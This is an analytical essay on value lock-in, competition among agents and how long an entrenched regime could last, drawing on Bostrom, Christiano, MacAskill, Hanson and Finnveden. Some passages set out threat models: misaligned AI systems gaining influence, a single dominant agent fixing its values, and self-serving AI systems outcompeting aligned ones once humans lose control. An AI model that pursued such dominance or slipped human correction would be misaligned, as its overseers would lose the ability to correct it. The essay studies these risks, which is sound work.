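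Competitive pressure on values is easy to overlook today. As Assadi points out, most people now live far above subsistence and can keep habits that bring no competitive advantage. Technology also changes conditions too quickly for any one set of institutions to drive out the rest. Both protections could disappear if growth and invention slow. Technological maturity might therefore help a dominant agent keep its values but make unusual values harder to keep in a competitive world.

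Digital minds could bring back subsistence living much sooner, because they can copy themselves almost instantly. If the economy doubled every year but the number of minds doubled every month, after one year 4,096 times as many minds would share twice the output. Average income would have fallen by a factor of about 2,000. Settling space would not help for long, because even colonists travelling at the speed of light could only add resources in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, while an unrestricted population grows exponentially.

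*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways that such competition could remove what people care about. In the first, uploaded minds start paying specialists to do parts of their thinking. An upload might buy time on an arithmetic module, then hire a language module, and finally let an executive module make its decisions. More efficient rivals gradually displace those who keep doing all their own thinking. Eventually the economy might consist of very clever modules with no complete minds, and perhaps nobody conscious to enjoy the wealth.

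In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but give up humour, love, games and friendship, because endless dull work pays best. Bostrom considers whether such activities would survive as displays. Peacocks grow extravagant tails partly to prove their fitness, and people may make art for a similar reason. But an agent that could let an auditor inspect its mind or its accounts wouldn't need such displays. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroy their own property.

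Bostrom argues that past progress gives us no good reason to rule out either scenario, though he doesn't claim that either will happen. The first requires that human-like minds are an inefficient way to bundle abilities together and that the more efficient bundles aren't conscious. Nobody knows whether either condition is true.

A population can lose such a competition without dying out. If ten billion people go on living pleasant lives while their competitors fill the galaxy, they control an ever smaller share of its resources. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because of everything those people could have done with the rest.

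One might hope that people who value consciousness or play would simply pay to keep them. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not be enough:

1. More productive agents could steal from the others, or lobby governments for laws that favour themselves.
2. Some people or their descendants could lose interest in such things, and there may be no equal flow in the other direction.
3. Their survival may be a public good. Suppose each pound that someone spends on preserving them is worth a thousandth of a penny to each of a million people. The total benefit is £10, but the person who paid gets almost none of it, so everyone waits for someone else to pay.

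Governments could tax outsourcing and subsidise complete minds. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its neighbours, so the same competition would continue between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process, though he warns that creating one might make a permanent oppressive regime more likely.

### How much a small handicap costs

Bostrom's conclusion is most worrying if even a slight disadvantage is eventually fatal. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One cares only about growth and expands by 2.0% a year, while the other spends a little on things it enjoys and expands by 1.9%. With continuous compounding, the first will have about 22,000 times as much as the second after 10,000 years.

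| Years | Growth of the faster group | Its size relative to the slower group | Slower group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 million times | 2.7 | 27% |
| 2,500 | 5 × 10²¹ times | 12 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ times | 22,000 | 0.005% |

The last row is physically impossible if the groups are accumulating matter and energy, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growth would have to stop long before then. If the faster group has multiplied its resources by *F* when growth stops, and the slower group's growth rate was lower by a fraction *s*, the faster group will be *F*ˢ times as large as the slower one. Here *s* is 0.05, because 1.9% is 5% less than 2.0%. If the faster group grew from one star system to all 10²² accessible ones, it would finish about 13 times as large as the slower group. It would finish only 5% larger if *s* were 0.001, and 100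 billion times as large if *s* were 0.5.

In this formula, the outcome depends on how large the handicap is and how much room there is to grow, so it is the same whether the groups double every century or every week. Small luxuries might therefore survive even a long period of competition, but a way of life that halved a group's growth rate would not.

The speed of light will also limit exponential growth. Once a group uses every star it can reach, its resources grow only as fast as its frontier moves outward. Suppose two groups expand into separate regions, one at 99% of the speed of light and the other at 98%. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the ratio between their territories is (0.99/0.98)³, or about 1.03. The faster group's territory stays about 3% larger, whether they expand for a thousand years or a billion.

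If the groups are racing for the same stars, the faster one does much better. Suppose that probes can fly past occupied stars and that whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The slower group then gets only the stars inside a sphere around its home. If the two homes are a distance *d* apart and the second group is slower by a small fraction δ, the sphere's radius is roughly *d*/(2δ). For homes 10 light-years apart and speeds of 98% and 99% of light speed, the radius is about 490 light-years, and the faster group gets everything beyond it.

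With a difference of one part in a million, the radius is 5 million light-years, which includes the Andromeda galaxy. If the difference is one part in a trillion, the penalty suggested earlier for carrying a record of values, the radius is 5 trillion light-years. That is much farther than anyone can ever travel, so the two groups would divide the reachable stars almost equally.

### What a race for the stars could waste

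Equal shares would be worth less if the groups used up most of their resources in the race. Competition has this effect at the leading edge in Hanson's model of colonisation. Suppose each frontier colony launches a thousand probes and two survive to found new colonies. Another lineage could move ahead by building fewer but faster probes, of which only one survives on average. In the long run, each colony at the very front has one surviving successor, and all of its growth goes into replacing losses.

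Tough probes are also highly valuable in the model. If only one in a trillion ordinary probes survives a journey, a colony can expect one to arrive if it sends a million probes that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the front would ignore any resource that took too long to exploit, so a slower group with different values might follow and use those resources. A second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would still cover about half its volume. A central question in *Space races* is how much even very aggressive expansion would leave behind, which determines whether arriving second is worth anything.

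### Copying the best strategy

Patient agents could keep up with competitors by putting off what they enjoy. An agent that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips both need resources first, so both can build the same factories and launch the same probes. They have to behave differently only once the competition for resources is over. Extra speed becomes less useful as unclaimed stars run out, because fewer places are left to reach. An agent would therefore burn the last star only if it valued burning it, not to travel faster.

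*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gave this idea its usual name. The assumption is that whatever an AI system with other goals does to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can do something equivalent and gain a similar amount. The influence has to be flexible, so that its owners can decide later how to use it. Under this assumption, if humans and AI systems that serve them started with 99% of all resources, they could expect to keep about 99%.

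Where the assumption holds, agents still compete, but their values do not affect who wins, so the initial distribution of values can last. This would be a kind of lock-in without a dominant agent.

One of Wei Dai's two objections in the discussion of the post was that people often care more about the present than the future. If AI systems with other goals hold 10% of resources and people spend half of the remaining 90% on themselves now, the AI systems' share of what is left for the future rises to about 18%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that leaves the later competition unchanged. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could cost much of the potential value of the universe.

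Dai's other objection is that an AI system that respects its user's current wishes will also act on the user's mistakes, and may be unable to use a strategy the user can't understand. Christiano answered that he meant broad wishes, such as gaining flexible influence while staying in control. He still worried that people would misuse their influence, for instance by handing resources to an AI system that seemed like a good idea at the time.

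### Where copying fails

Competition can harm everyone's values or favour some values over others, and these problems need different solutions. In an arms race between two agents that both want happy citizens, each builds weapons because the other does. If each spends 90% of its resources on the race, better coordination could solve the problem, because both would gain from an agreement to spend 10%.

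An agreement to slow the race would not help against an agent that wants only to expand and consume. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy's resources lets colonists reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maker and an agent that values happy people would both gladly agree to a slower race, because each has a use for the galaxy. The pure expander has no use for it except to expand faster, so it has nothing to gain from the agreement. The others must then either burn galaxies too, which leaves less for what they value, or lose the race.

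Moral rules can be a handicap in competition. An agent that refuses to lie or enslave anyone can't copy a strategy that depends on lying or slavery. Humans are also vulnerable because their bodies need clean air and food, and because an enemy can threaten them with a plague that wouldn't harm a computer. Some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others, whether or not they are better.

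The most general objection is that an agent can grow faster if it cares less about what its successors want. Every agent that improves itself or founds colonies has to decide how carefully to check that its successors want the same things it does. An agent that is happy for almost any successor to prosper can skip most of these checks and try bold new designs. If checking slows a more careful agent's growth by 5%, then by the formula above, the less careful one will have 13 times the resources once they have divided up 10²² star systems.

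An agent that recklessly creates successors unlike itself leaves few copies of its own values, so competition might favour an intermediate level of faithfulness in passing values on. The best level probably depends on how much unclaimed territory or how many unexplored designs remain. As these run out, speed matters less and keeping control of what the agent already owns matters more.

Values and competition seem most likely to stay linked early on, while agents are changing their own designs quickly and can't yet verify the results. Later, checking a successor may take only a tiny fraction of an agent's resources, and an *s* of 0.001 would hardly matter. But by then, events in the early period may already have determined which values remain.

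A world of pure expanders might still contain some things we value. They would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and perhaps cooperate, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. But they seem much less likely to stay kind to the weak, since that brings them no obvious advantage. Constant competition might also produce a great deal of suffering, as it does in nature.

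### Three ways to stop competitive pressure

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle allow people to choose their future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but have bad long-run effects.
- Independent powers could coordinate strongly enough to prevent such practices themselves.
- Defence could be so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors.

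If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that no world government will form, a 60% chance that coordination will also fail in that case, and a 50% chance that defence won't be strong enough if both are missing. The lower bound is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 18%. If there is also a 10% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the lower bound falls to about 16%. These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. He argues that one has to be very confident about at least one of the conditions to dismiss the danger.

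Coordination without a government sometimes works well. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another, so they needed no outside police. National governments also managed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer without a world government to force them. But colonies around different stars couldn't spot cheating at once, as fishers who share a harbour can.

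Even rational powers may fail to agree on a peaceful split. Suppose two states dispute resources worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War would be worth 50 on average to the first state and 30 to the second, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave the first state between 50 and 70. They might not reach one if they disagreed about the odds and neither could reveal its strength without giving away military secrets. The second state might also refuse because the deal would strengthen its rival. If receiving its share raised the first state's chance of winning to 75%, nothing would stop it from demanding more.

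Technology could reduce both problems. States could leave large deposits with a third party and lose them if they broke the agreement, or they could jointly build machines to enforce it. Some writers expect AI systems to prove their intentions by showing one another their code. Assadi is sceptical of the more confident versions of this idea because a neural network may be as hard to read as a brain.

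Even readable code can mislead. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write harmful software that looks innocent. Its 2015 task was a program for checking nuclear warheads, and the winning entry would confirm an object as a genuine warhead even if it contained very little nuclear material. A state could have used it to claim credit for disarming while keeping its real weapons.

Coordination would also be easier if people came to want the same things. Better evidence might settle disputes that are really about facts, and careful reflection might bring moral views together. Greater wealth might help too, because people who have plenty gain less from robbing their neighbours. But this depends on people getting less satisfaction from each extra unit of wealth, which might not be true of new kinds of minds.

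### Locking in a division of resources

Assadi's third condition, *defence dominance*, means that territory requires far fewer resources to hold than to take. It could make an early division of resources permanent, even if no single agent controlled everything.

Suppose three groups hold 50, 30 and 20 units of resources when the last free stars run out, and the smallest spends 2 units on defence. If an attacker must spend ten units to overcome each unit of defence, the largest group would spend 20 units to capture the remaining 18, a net loss of 2. If one unit of attack could match one unit of defence, it could capture all 18 by spending little more than 2. When defence is strong, the smallest group can therefore spend 90% of its resources on whatever it likes, however inefficient that is. The other two may grow more productive without becoming more dangerous to it, unless they become so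 much richer that even the losses from a wasteful war seem small to them.

Ownership would then depend on what happened before all the stars were claimed. A group that launched its probes a few years late, or lost an early battle, might have a smaller share for billions of years. If each owner also kept its values stable, the mixture of values would be locked in along with the territory. Owners could still change that mixture by trading, gambling or persuading one another, since defence dominance rules out only conquest.

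Isolation has sometimes protected a way of life. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers long after farmers had taken over most good land on the continents, because farmers couldn't reach them by ship. Their protection weakened when sailors learned to cross the ocean. A group that relied on strong defences would face a similar danger as long as new weapons kept appearing.

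Distance may provide much better protection in space, since the expansion of the universe will put other groups of galaxies out of reach in tens of billions of years. Before then, it's uncertain whether defence will have the advantage. Defenders can prepare for thousands of years while an invasion fleet is on its way, but a projectile travelling close to the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as they saw it coming.

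A secure division of resources would not guarantee peace beforehand, because each group would know that its early share might be permanent and so have a strong reason to race. Agents with unusual values would have to compete as hard as the rest until their shares were secure, and still hold those values afterward.

### What many agents could do better

A world with several AI systems of similar strength gives people more chances to learn. If the first system turns out to have bad goals, the others may be able to contain it while developers build a better one. Researchers in 2015 did not foresee the language models that followed, and they would almost certainly have failed to design safeguards for GPT-4 without ever seeing such a model. Developers found workable methods by trying them on earlier models. If one agent dominates, people might not get a chance to correct their first serious mistake.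 Even with several systems, trial and error works only if people can survive the mistakes, which requires that no single system be able to destroy everything.

Dividing resources among many agents also spreads the risk that they will serve bad values. Suppose a dominant agent would have a 50% chance of having good values, while in a divided world agents with good values would hold half the resources and nobody would waste any. If value is proportional to resources, the two options have the same expected value, but a dominant agent could leave nothing good. If competition wasted 40% of all resources, the divided world would be worth only 30% of the best outcome, compared with an expected 50% under a dominant agent. Someone who cared only about expected value would then prefer the dominant agent.

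Groups with different moral views can also gain by trading. For example, two groups might each own half of the Milky Way and half of 99 other galaxies. One wants to leave the Milky Way wild and cares little about anywhere else. The other wants as many happy people as possible and doesn't mind where they live. If the second group gives up its half of the Milky Way in exchange for one distant galaxy, the first group can protect the whole Milky Way and the second has room for more people. A dominant agent that held only one of these views would have no reason to compromise. The groups would need a way to enforce the deal, perhaps with guardians like the nightwatchmen described earlier.

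Finally, neighbouring societies provide evidence about values that people cannot get from argument alone. People who live under a cruel custom may never question it until they see another society manage without it. But a custom can also spread because it helps a society grow or win wars, so its adoption by a large majority of societies would not show that it was right. A dominant agent that kept a variety of societies within its territory would still decide which of them could continue.

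### Central control and a decentralised ecology compared

Neither control by one agent nor competition among many is clearly better for every set of values. Which is better depends mainly on how many resources competition wastes and on whether defence is strong enough to protect agents that stop competing.

| | Central control by one agent | Decentralised ecology |
|---|---|---|
| **Drift** | The agent can check its parts against the original record, but a shared flaw can spread everywhere | Groups drift separately, and values that speed up growth spread unless defence or agreements protect the others |
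| **Waste** | There are no outside rivals to arm against or race to the stars, but poor planning may go unnoticed | Rivals expose inefficient methods, but groups may burn most of their resources on weapons and speed |
| **Error correction** | Random faults are easy to repair, but nobody outside can correct the agent's own mistakes | Groups can learn from one another's failures, as long as no single failure destroys them all |
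| **Moral progress** | It happens only if the agent allows its values to change | Societies can test different views, but the views that spread may be useful instead of right |
| **Worst cases** | One set of bad values rules everywhere, possibly for billions of years | War destroys everyone, competition removes everything worth having, or cruelty continues in territories that nobody else can enter |

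## How long a lock-in could last, and what could undo it

A bad lock-in could be a dark age that lasts a thousand years, or it could last as long as the stars and determine almost everything that ever happens. Which is more likely depends on the regime's hazard rate (its chance of ending in a given year, if it has survived until then) and on whether that rate falls over time.

### The arithmetic of lasting

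If a regime has a constant yearly risk *h* of ending, its chance of lasting *t* years is about e^(−*ht*). For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, *h* has to be about 1 in 10 million, and for a trillion years, about 1 in 10 trillion. The average historical empire's yearly risk was 0.34%.

These figures assume that we know the risk. Suppose that a new regime has an 80% chance of facing a yearly risk of 0.1%, and a 20% chance of having cut its risk to 1 in 10 billion. The average of these risks is 0.08%, and a regime that faced that risk every year would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. But this regime's chance of lasting that long is almost 20%, nearly all of it from the possibility that its risk is 1 in 10 billion. If the regime were still in place after 10,000 years, an observer could be more than 99.9% sure that it had the lower risk. The failure of most past regimes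 is therefore better evidence about the next thousand years than about the next million.

No regime with a constant risk of ending can last forever, however small the risk is. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) show in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that the chance of surviving forever stays above zero only if the risks of all the periods add up to a finite total, because that chance is the product of the chances of surviving each period.

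Their example is an entity that keeps backups and replaces any that it loses. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of destruction each year, and the entity adds one copy when it reaches 10 years old, another at 100, another at 1,000 and so on. It has one copy for the first 9 years, two until year 99 and three until year 999. The first period adds 9% to the total risk of losing every copy, the second 0.9% and the third 0.09%. The risk over all periods adds up to 10%, so the entity has about a 90% chance of surviving forever, although it keeps only 7 copies in year one million and 13 in year one trillion.

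The yearly risk of a lock-in ending can also fall toward zero too slowly for the lock-in to last forever. If the risk is 10% in the first year, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, the chance of lasting a million years is about 24%, and the chance of lasting a trillion is about 6%. Over longer periods the chance keeps falling toward zero, because the yearly risks add up to infinity.

Sandberg and Armstrong expect the practical limit to come from risks that affect every copy at once, which extra copies do not reduce.

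### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could stay in power for a million years by securing one term at a time, each longer than the last. MacAskill imagines a world government that will very probably stay in power for 10 years. It uses that time to make staying in power for the next 20 years very likely, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The table shows the chance of surviving each term if the risk of losing power stays at 5% per term, and if it starts at 5% and halves with each term.

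| Term | Length of term (years) | Total years in power | Chance of lasting, 5% risk every term | Chance of lasting, risk halves every term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 90% | 93% |
| 5 | 160 | 310 | 77% | 91% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% |
| 17 | 655,360 | 1.3 million | 42% | 90% |
| 37 | 690 billion | 1.4 trillion | 15% | 90% |

If the risk of collapse stays constant, the government eventually falls, though it might take trillions of years. But if the risk starts at 5% and keeps halving, the total is 5% + 2.5% + 1.25% and so on, which never exceeds 10%, so the government has about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

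Even in the first case, the argument assumes that someone keeps finding ways to make the government much safer. A steady 5% risk per term means that the yearly risk falls from about 0.5% in the first decade, which is worse than the average empire's, to about 1 in 13 million by the seventeenth term. If the improvements stopped after the fifth term and the yearly risk stayed at that term's level, the government would last about another 3,000 years on average.

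Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons why a ruler might keep making its rule more stable. The ruler doesn't have to do everything stability requires at once, or have all the necessary technology at the start. A group can also begin before it knows what it wants to lock in. It might first make society stable in other ways, then become surer of its values over hundreds of years, so there might be no clear moment when lock-in happened. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

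Even rulers who care only about their own lifetimes would have a reason to build a very stable government. Finnveden and colleagues expect advanced AI to speed up both technological and political change. If history ran 100 times as fast, an 80-year life would contain 8,000 years' worth of upheaval, about four times as much as the longest-lived empires survived. Rulers who had built a government stable enough to survive that might need little extra effort to make it last much longer.

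The table gives only the chance that the government stays in power, so the chance of value lock-in is lower unless the ruler also prevents value drift.

### How confident to be

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They are less confident about billions or trillions of years, because the civilisation would need enough technology to leave Earth, it might meet aliens, and something unexpected might happen to the universe, which people have studied scientifically for only a few hundred years.

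They consider aliens the most likely of these to upset a lock-in. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they see fairly robust support for a probability of at least 20%. Both figures are for whether such a society is possible. If that probability is 20%, and people who could build one had a one in ten chance of doing so, the chance that one will exist is only 2%.

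### A change of mind, an amendment or a flaw

The simplest way for a lock-in to end is for the ruler to choose to end it. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later give up power or think hard about his values, but doubts that this would happen. Moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views against critics, whom a dictator can avoid. Dictators are also more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

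A ruler who lives for a very long time has many chances to change his mind, but also to make himself unable to change it. Suppose that each century he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving up power and a 1 in 100 chance of altering his own mind so that he never will. One of these will eventually happen, and the alteration is ten times as likely to come first. A machine built to keep its goal is in effect already in that altered state. A change of mind is therefore realistic mainly for human rulers, and mainly early in their rule.

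An amendment rule lets other people change the regime only if they can still come to want something different. If a regime designs its citizens to support it, they could hold a free vote every year for a billion years without changing it.

People might also fail to notice that their values no longer suit their situation. In simulations of people with personal AI assistants, Tomašev and colleagues suddenly changed the social norms and counted the steps until average welfare returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took much longer when the assistants pulled people strongly toward a slowly updating model of their values. People's values and the assistants' models went out of date together, so people had little reason to stop using the assistants. This is only a model, but it suggests that people who still have the right to amend the rules could lose the ability to see when they should.

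A hidden flaw could end a lock-in against everyone's wishes, and a ruler could not exclude such a flaw just by waiting. If a system runs for *n* years without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its yearly risk of failure is below about 3/*n*. A thousand years without failure is compatible with a risk of 0.3% a year, and it would take 30 million years to show that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year. A million copies could collect 30 million years of experience in 30 years, but this would reveal only flaws that affect copies separately. A flaw triggered by a rare event in the outside world could stay hidden until it made all the copies fail together.

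*Survival Strategies* (2008), a theoretical paper about what it takes to survive forever, distinguishes between "being many", which is how natural selection works, and "being smart", which a civilisation or an individual has to rely on. Being smart runs into problems when the survivor can modify itself. A dominant agent would also have to rely on being smart, because all its copies share one set of values.

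A lock-in could end without the future becoming open again. The flaw that ended it might leave power with a faction that locks in its own values, or it might leave nobody alive.

### Aliens and the expanding universe

A dominant agent could control everything that came from Earth and still meet rivals from elsewhere. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects such a meeting in roughly a billion years, so he thinks the debate isn't about lock-in that lasts forever.

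His estimate comes from a model of aliens who expand fast and visibly change the regions they occupy. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) begins with the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared very early. If life must get through *n* very unlikely steps to reach our level, its chance of getting there within a time *T* grows in proportion to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, their middle estimate, life is a million times as likely to reach our level on a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth. Many small stars will far outlive the Sun, so most civilisations should appear long after ours.

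One proposal is that expanding aliens will fill the universe and stop later civilisations from arising in the regions they hold. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky, as we do, must then have appeared before this happened. A model based on this proposal uses the date when humanity appeared to estimate how often such aliens arise. Their expansion is inferred to be fast, because if it were slower, we would probably see large altered regions in our sky. On these assumptions, we could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

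Each of these civilisations would eventually hold at most about 30 million galaxies, or 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord calculated we could still affect (*The Edges of Our Universe*, 2021). If the model is right, other civilisations will take most of the territory that a dominant agent might hope for.

The model relies heavily on one data point, our own date, which it treats as typical of civilisations that might expand. The puzzle is also weaker if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. Finnveden and colleagues cite another analysis in which we probably won't see aliens for billions of years, even on assumptions that make them fairly common. Either way, we have little reason to expect aliens to end a lock-in within the next few million years.

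Meeting aliens might not end the lock-in. If conquering occupied territory takes too many resources, the two sides will divide the universe between them, and the aliens will limit how far the agent's values spread but not how long those values last. If conquest is possible, it is hard to say who would win.

The expansion of the universe should eventually remove this danger. According to the standard theory, distances between groups of galaxies will come to double every 12 billion years. Gravity will hold our group of 55 galaxies together, but neighbouring groups will recede until even light can't cross the gap. Ord expects this in about 150 billion years. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* gives similar figures, with typical clusters isolated in about 120 billion years and our own group when the universe is 175 billion years old.

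An agent that controlled the whole group when isolation began would never face outsiders again. Isolation therefore limits the total risk from aliens. If the chance of a hostile encounter were 1 in a trillion each year, the total chance would be about 14% before isolation and zero afterwards. Without isolation, an encounter would be almost certain within ten trillion years. Isolation would protect a good society from conquest, but it would also prevent outsiders from rescuing people in a bad one.

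Usable energy sets a later limit. New stars will keep forming for between 1 trillion and 100 trillion years, and the smallest will burn for trillions of years. An agent might store fuel and continue after that, but matter may eventually decay. An isolated agent also has a fixed supply of matter, so it can't keep adding backups forever, even if it rarely needs a new one. Stars will therefore last long enough for a trillion-year lock-in, but an eternal one is probably impossible.

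### If the universe doesn't last that long

This timetable depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, staying constant. Recent surveys of galaxies and exploding stars suggest that it may be changing. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) fits some of these data with a model in which the part of dark energy that now drives the expansion fades, leaving a part that pulls space back together. In the best fit, the universe stops expanding in about 11 billion years and collapses about 9 billion years later. In that case, galaxy groups would never become isolated, and no lock-in could last longer than about 20 billion years.

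The evidence for collapse is much weaker than the evidence that something is wrong with the standard theory. The model fits the data with a wide range of values, including one for which the universe expands forever. According to *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026), dark energy could regain its strength, fade to almost nothing, or change sign and cause a collapse. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory, but *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) still describes collapse as a remote possibility.

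Finnveden and colleagues made their estimate before this work, when they knew of no such disruption in standard cosmology. The new results are a reason to be somewhat less confident that a lock-in could last a trillion years, but they don't affect whether one could last a few million.

### Keeping change possible on purpose

People who see a lock-in coming could decide in advance to keep later changes possible. The most ambitious proposal is the "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as fixing its values or settling other star systems. MacAskill thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on this.

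The delay would lose very little territory. Ord calculates that each year of waiting puts about three galaxies out of reach forever, or one part in 5 billion of the total. Ten thousand years of reflection would lose 0.0002% of the galaxies, a million years 0.02% and a billion years about 20%. The risk of disaster during the wait matters far more. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that ruined the future would, over ten thousand years, reduce the future's expected value by almost 10%, nearly 50,000 times as much as the lost galaxies would. So a long reflection is only a good idea in a society that is already very stable.

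Few governments would agree in advance to centuries of reflection. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes starting with something much shorter. The country that leads in AI could pause development for a month, then decide whether to extend the pause. Or all countries could send representatives to a convention, with a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI. If a month proved too short, the convention could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. A little reflection may convince people that they need more, which would use the logic of escape velocity for a better purpose.

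A commenter on the proposal pointed out that a ruler who extends his power wants the same thing each time, whereas people who are reflecting may change their minds, so it is less clear why their periods of reflection should keep getting longer. The commenter added that a series of ever longer constitutions looks like a gradual slide into lock-in. That seems right if renewal becomes a formality, because the series stays open only as long as the people who renew it could refuse.

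Expiry dates can force that decision. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless somebody reauthorises them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living generation. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

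Expiry dates keep the hazard rate from falling to zero. If a 20-year law has a 99% chance of passing each renewal, it has an even chance of lasting about 1,400 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. But this protection depends on who votes and what happens if they refuse to renew the law. Jefferson counted on new generations to vote, but they might never come to power if the old one stopped dying. And people will renew almost any law if the only alternative is a lawless race to claim the stars.

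The right interval is also hard to set. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as ours would experience 20 years between renewals as 20,000. So Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after society has done a certain amount of computation.

AI developers already face a small version of this choice. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally puts human oversight ahead of a model's other aims, because the model's values may have flaws that nobody has noticed. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, would require its models to accept being shut down. These documents state what the companies want, which is weaker evidence than the models' behavior. They also leave people in charge of correcting the models. A dominant agent that accepted every correction would still lock in its overseers' values if the overseers never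 changed their minds.

Some other aims push toward lock-in. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure other countries that its AI systems will never help to override their sovereignty. A lasting guarantee would have to bind each system's successors too, and would probably mean deliberately making the systems' goals hard to change. The paper concedes that the same technology could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

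### The lock-in paradox

A long reflection needs protection from anyone who would rather seize power than wait. MacAskill argues that to prevent a thorough lock-in of values, we have to lock in some institutions and ideas first, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Without them, he argues, followers of the ideologies that produced the strongest armies would suppress the other ideologies. He favours measures such as certain forms of free speech and international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from taking over a market.

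Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a central power strong enough to protect deliberation and limit competition is the most likely source of a lock-in. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past. In his view, many people want central control because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

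His warning is persuasive, but it doesn't show that competition is safer, and he accepts that competition may also make values converge in the long run. Suppose that unrestrained competition has a 30% chance of locking in bad values while people deliberate, and that a guardian would cut this to 5%. The guardian is worth having only if the chance that it locks in bad values itself is below about 26%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but a defender of the long reflection has to show that a guardian would add less risk than it removes, as well as that competition is dangerous.

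The best response to Hanson is probably to give the guardian as little to do as possible. Forethought takes this approach with its nightwatchmen. It calls their introduction a lock-in event, but suggests that it may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe. A guardian that only stops people from destroying or conquering one another leaves most questions open, as long as it keeps to its narrow code.

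The future can be locked in just as firmly without a guardian. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems in which people at first favour aligned systems and later lose control. This early control affects how common each type of system is, but not which type grows fastest afterwards. If some systems serve only themselves and people no longer do enough to reward alignment, the aligned systems eventually disappear.

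People could change the incentives later, but the aligned systems would have to recover from a much smaller share. If they had been falling behind for a thousand years, they would need an equally strong advantage for another thousand to restore the balance. If the last aligned system had vanished by then, someone would need both a stored copy and enough power to bring it back.

Once colonists have left for space, even a change of incentives might come too late to undo a lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues count it as lock-in if many independent groups send colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible, even though no ruler would be in charge. If the colonists left at 99% of the speed of light and the people at home changed their minds a century later, a message calling them back would take 9,900 years to reach them, and they could ignore it.
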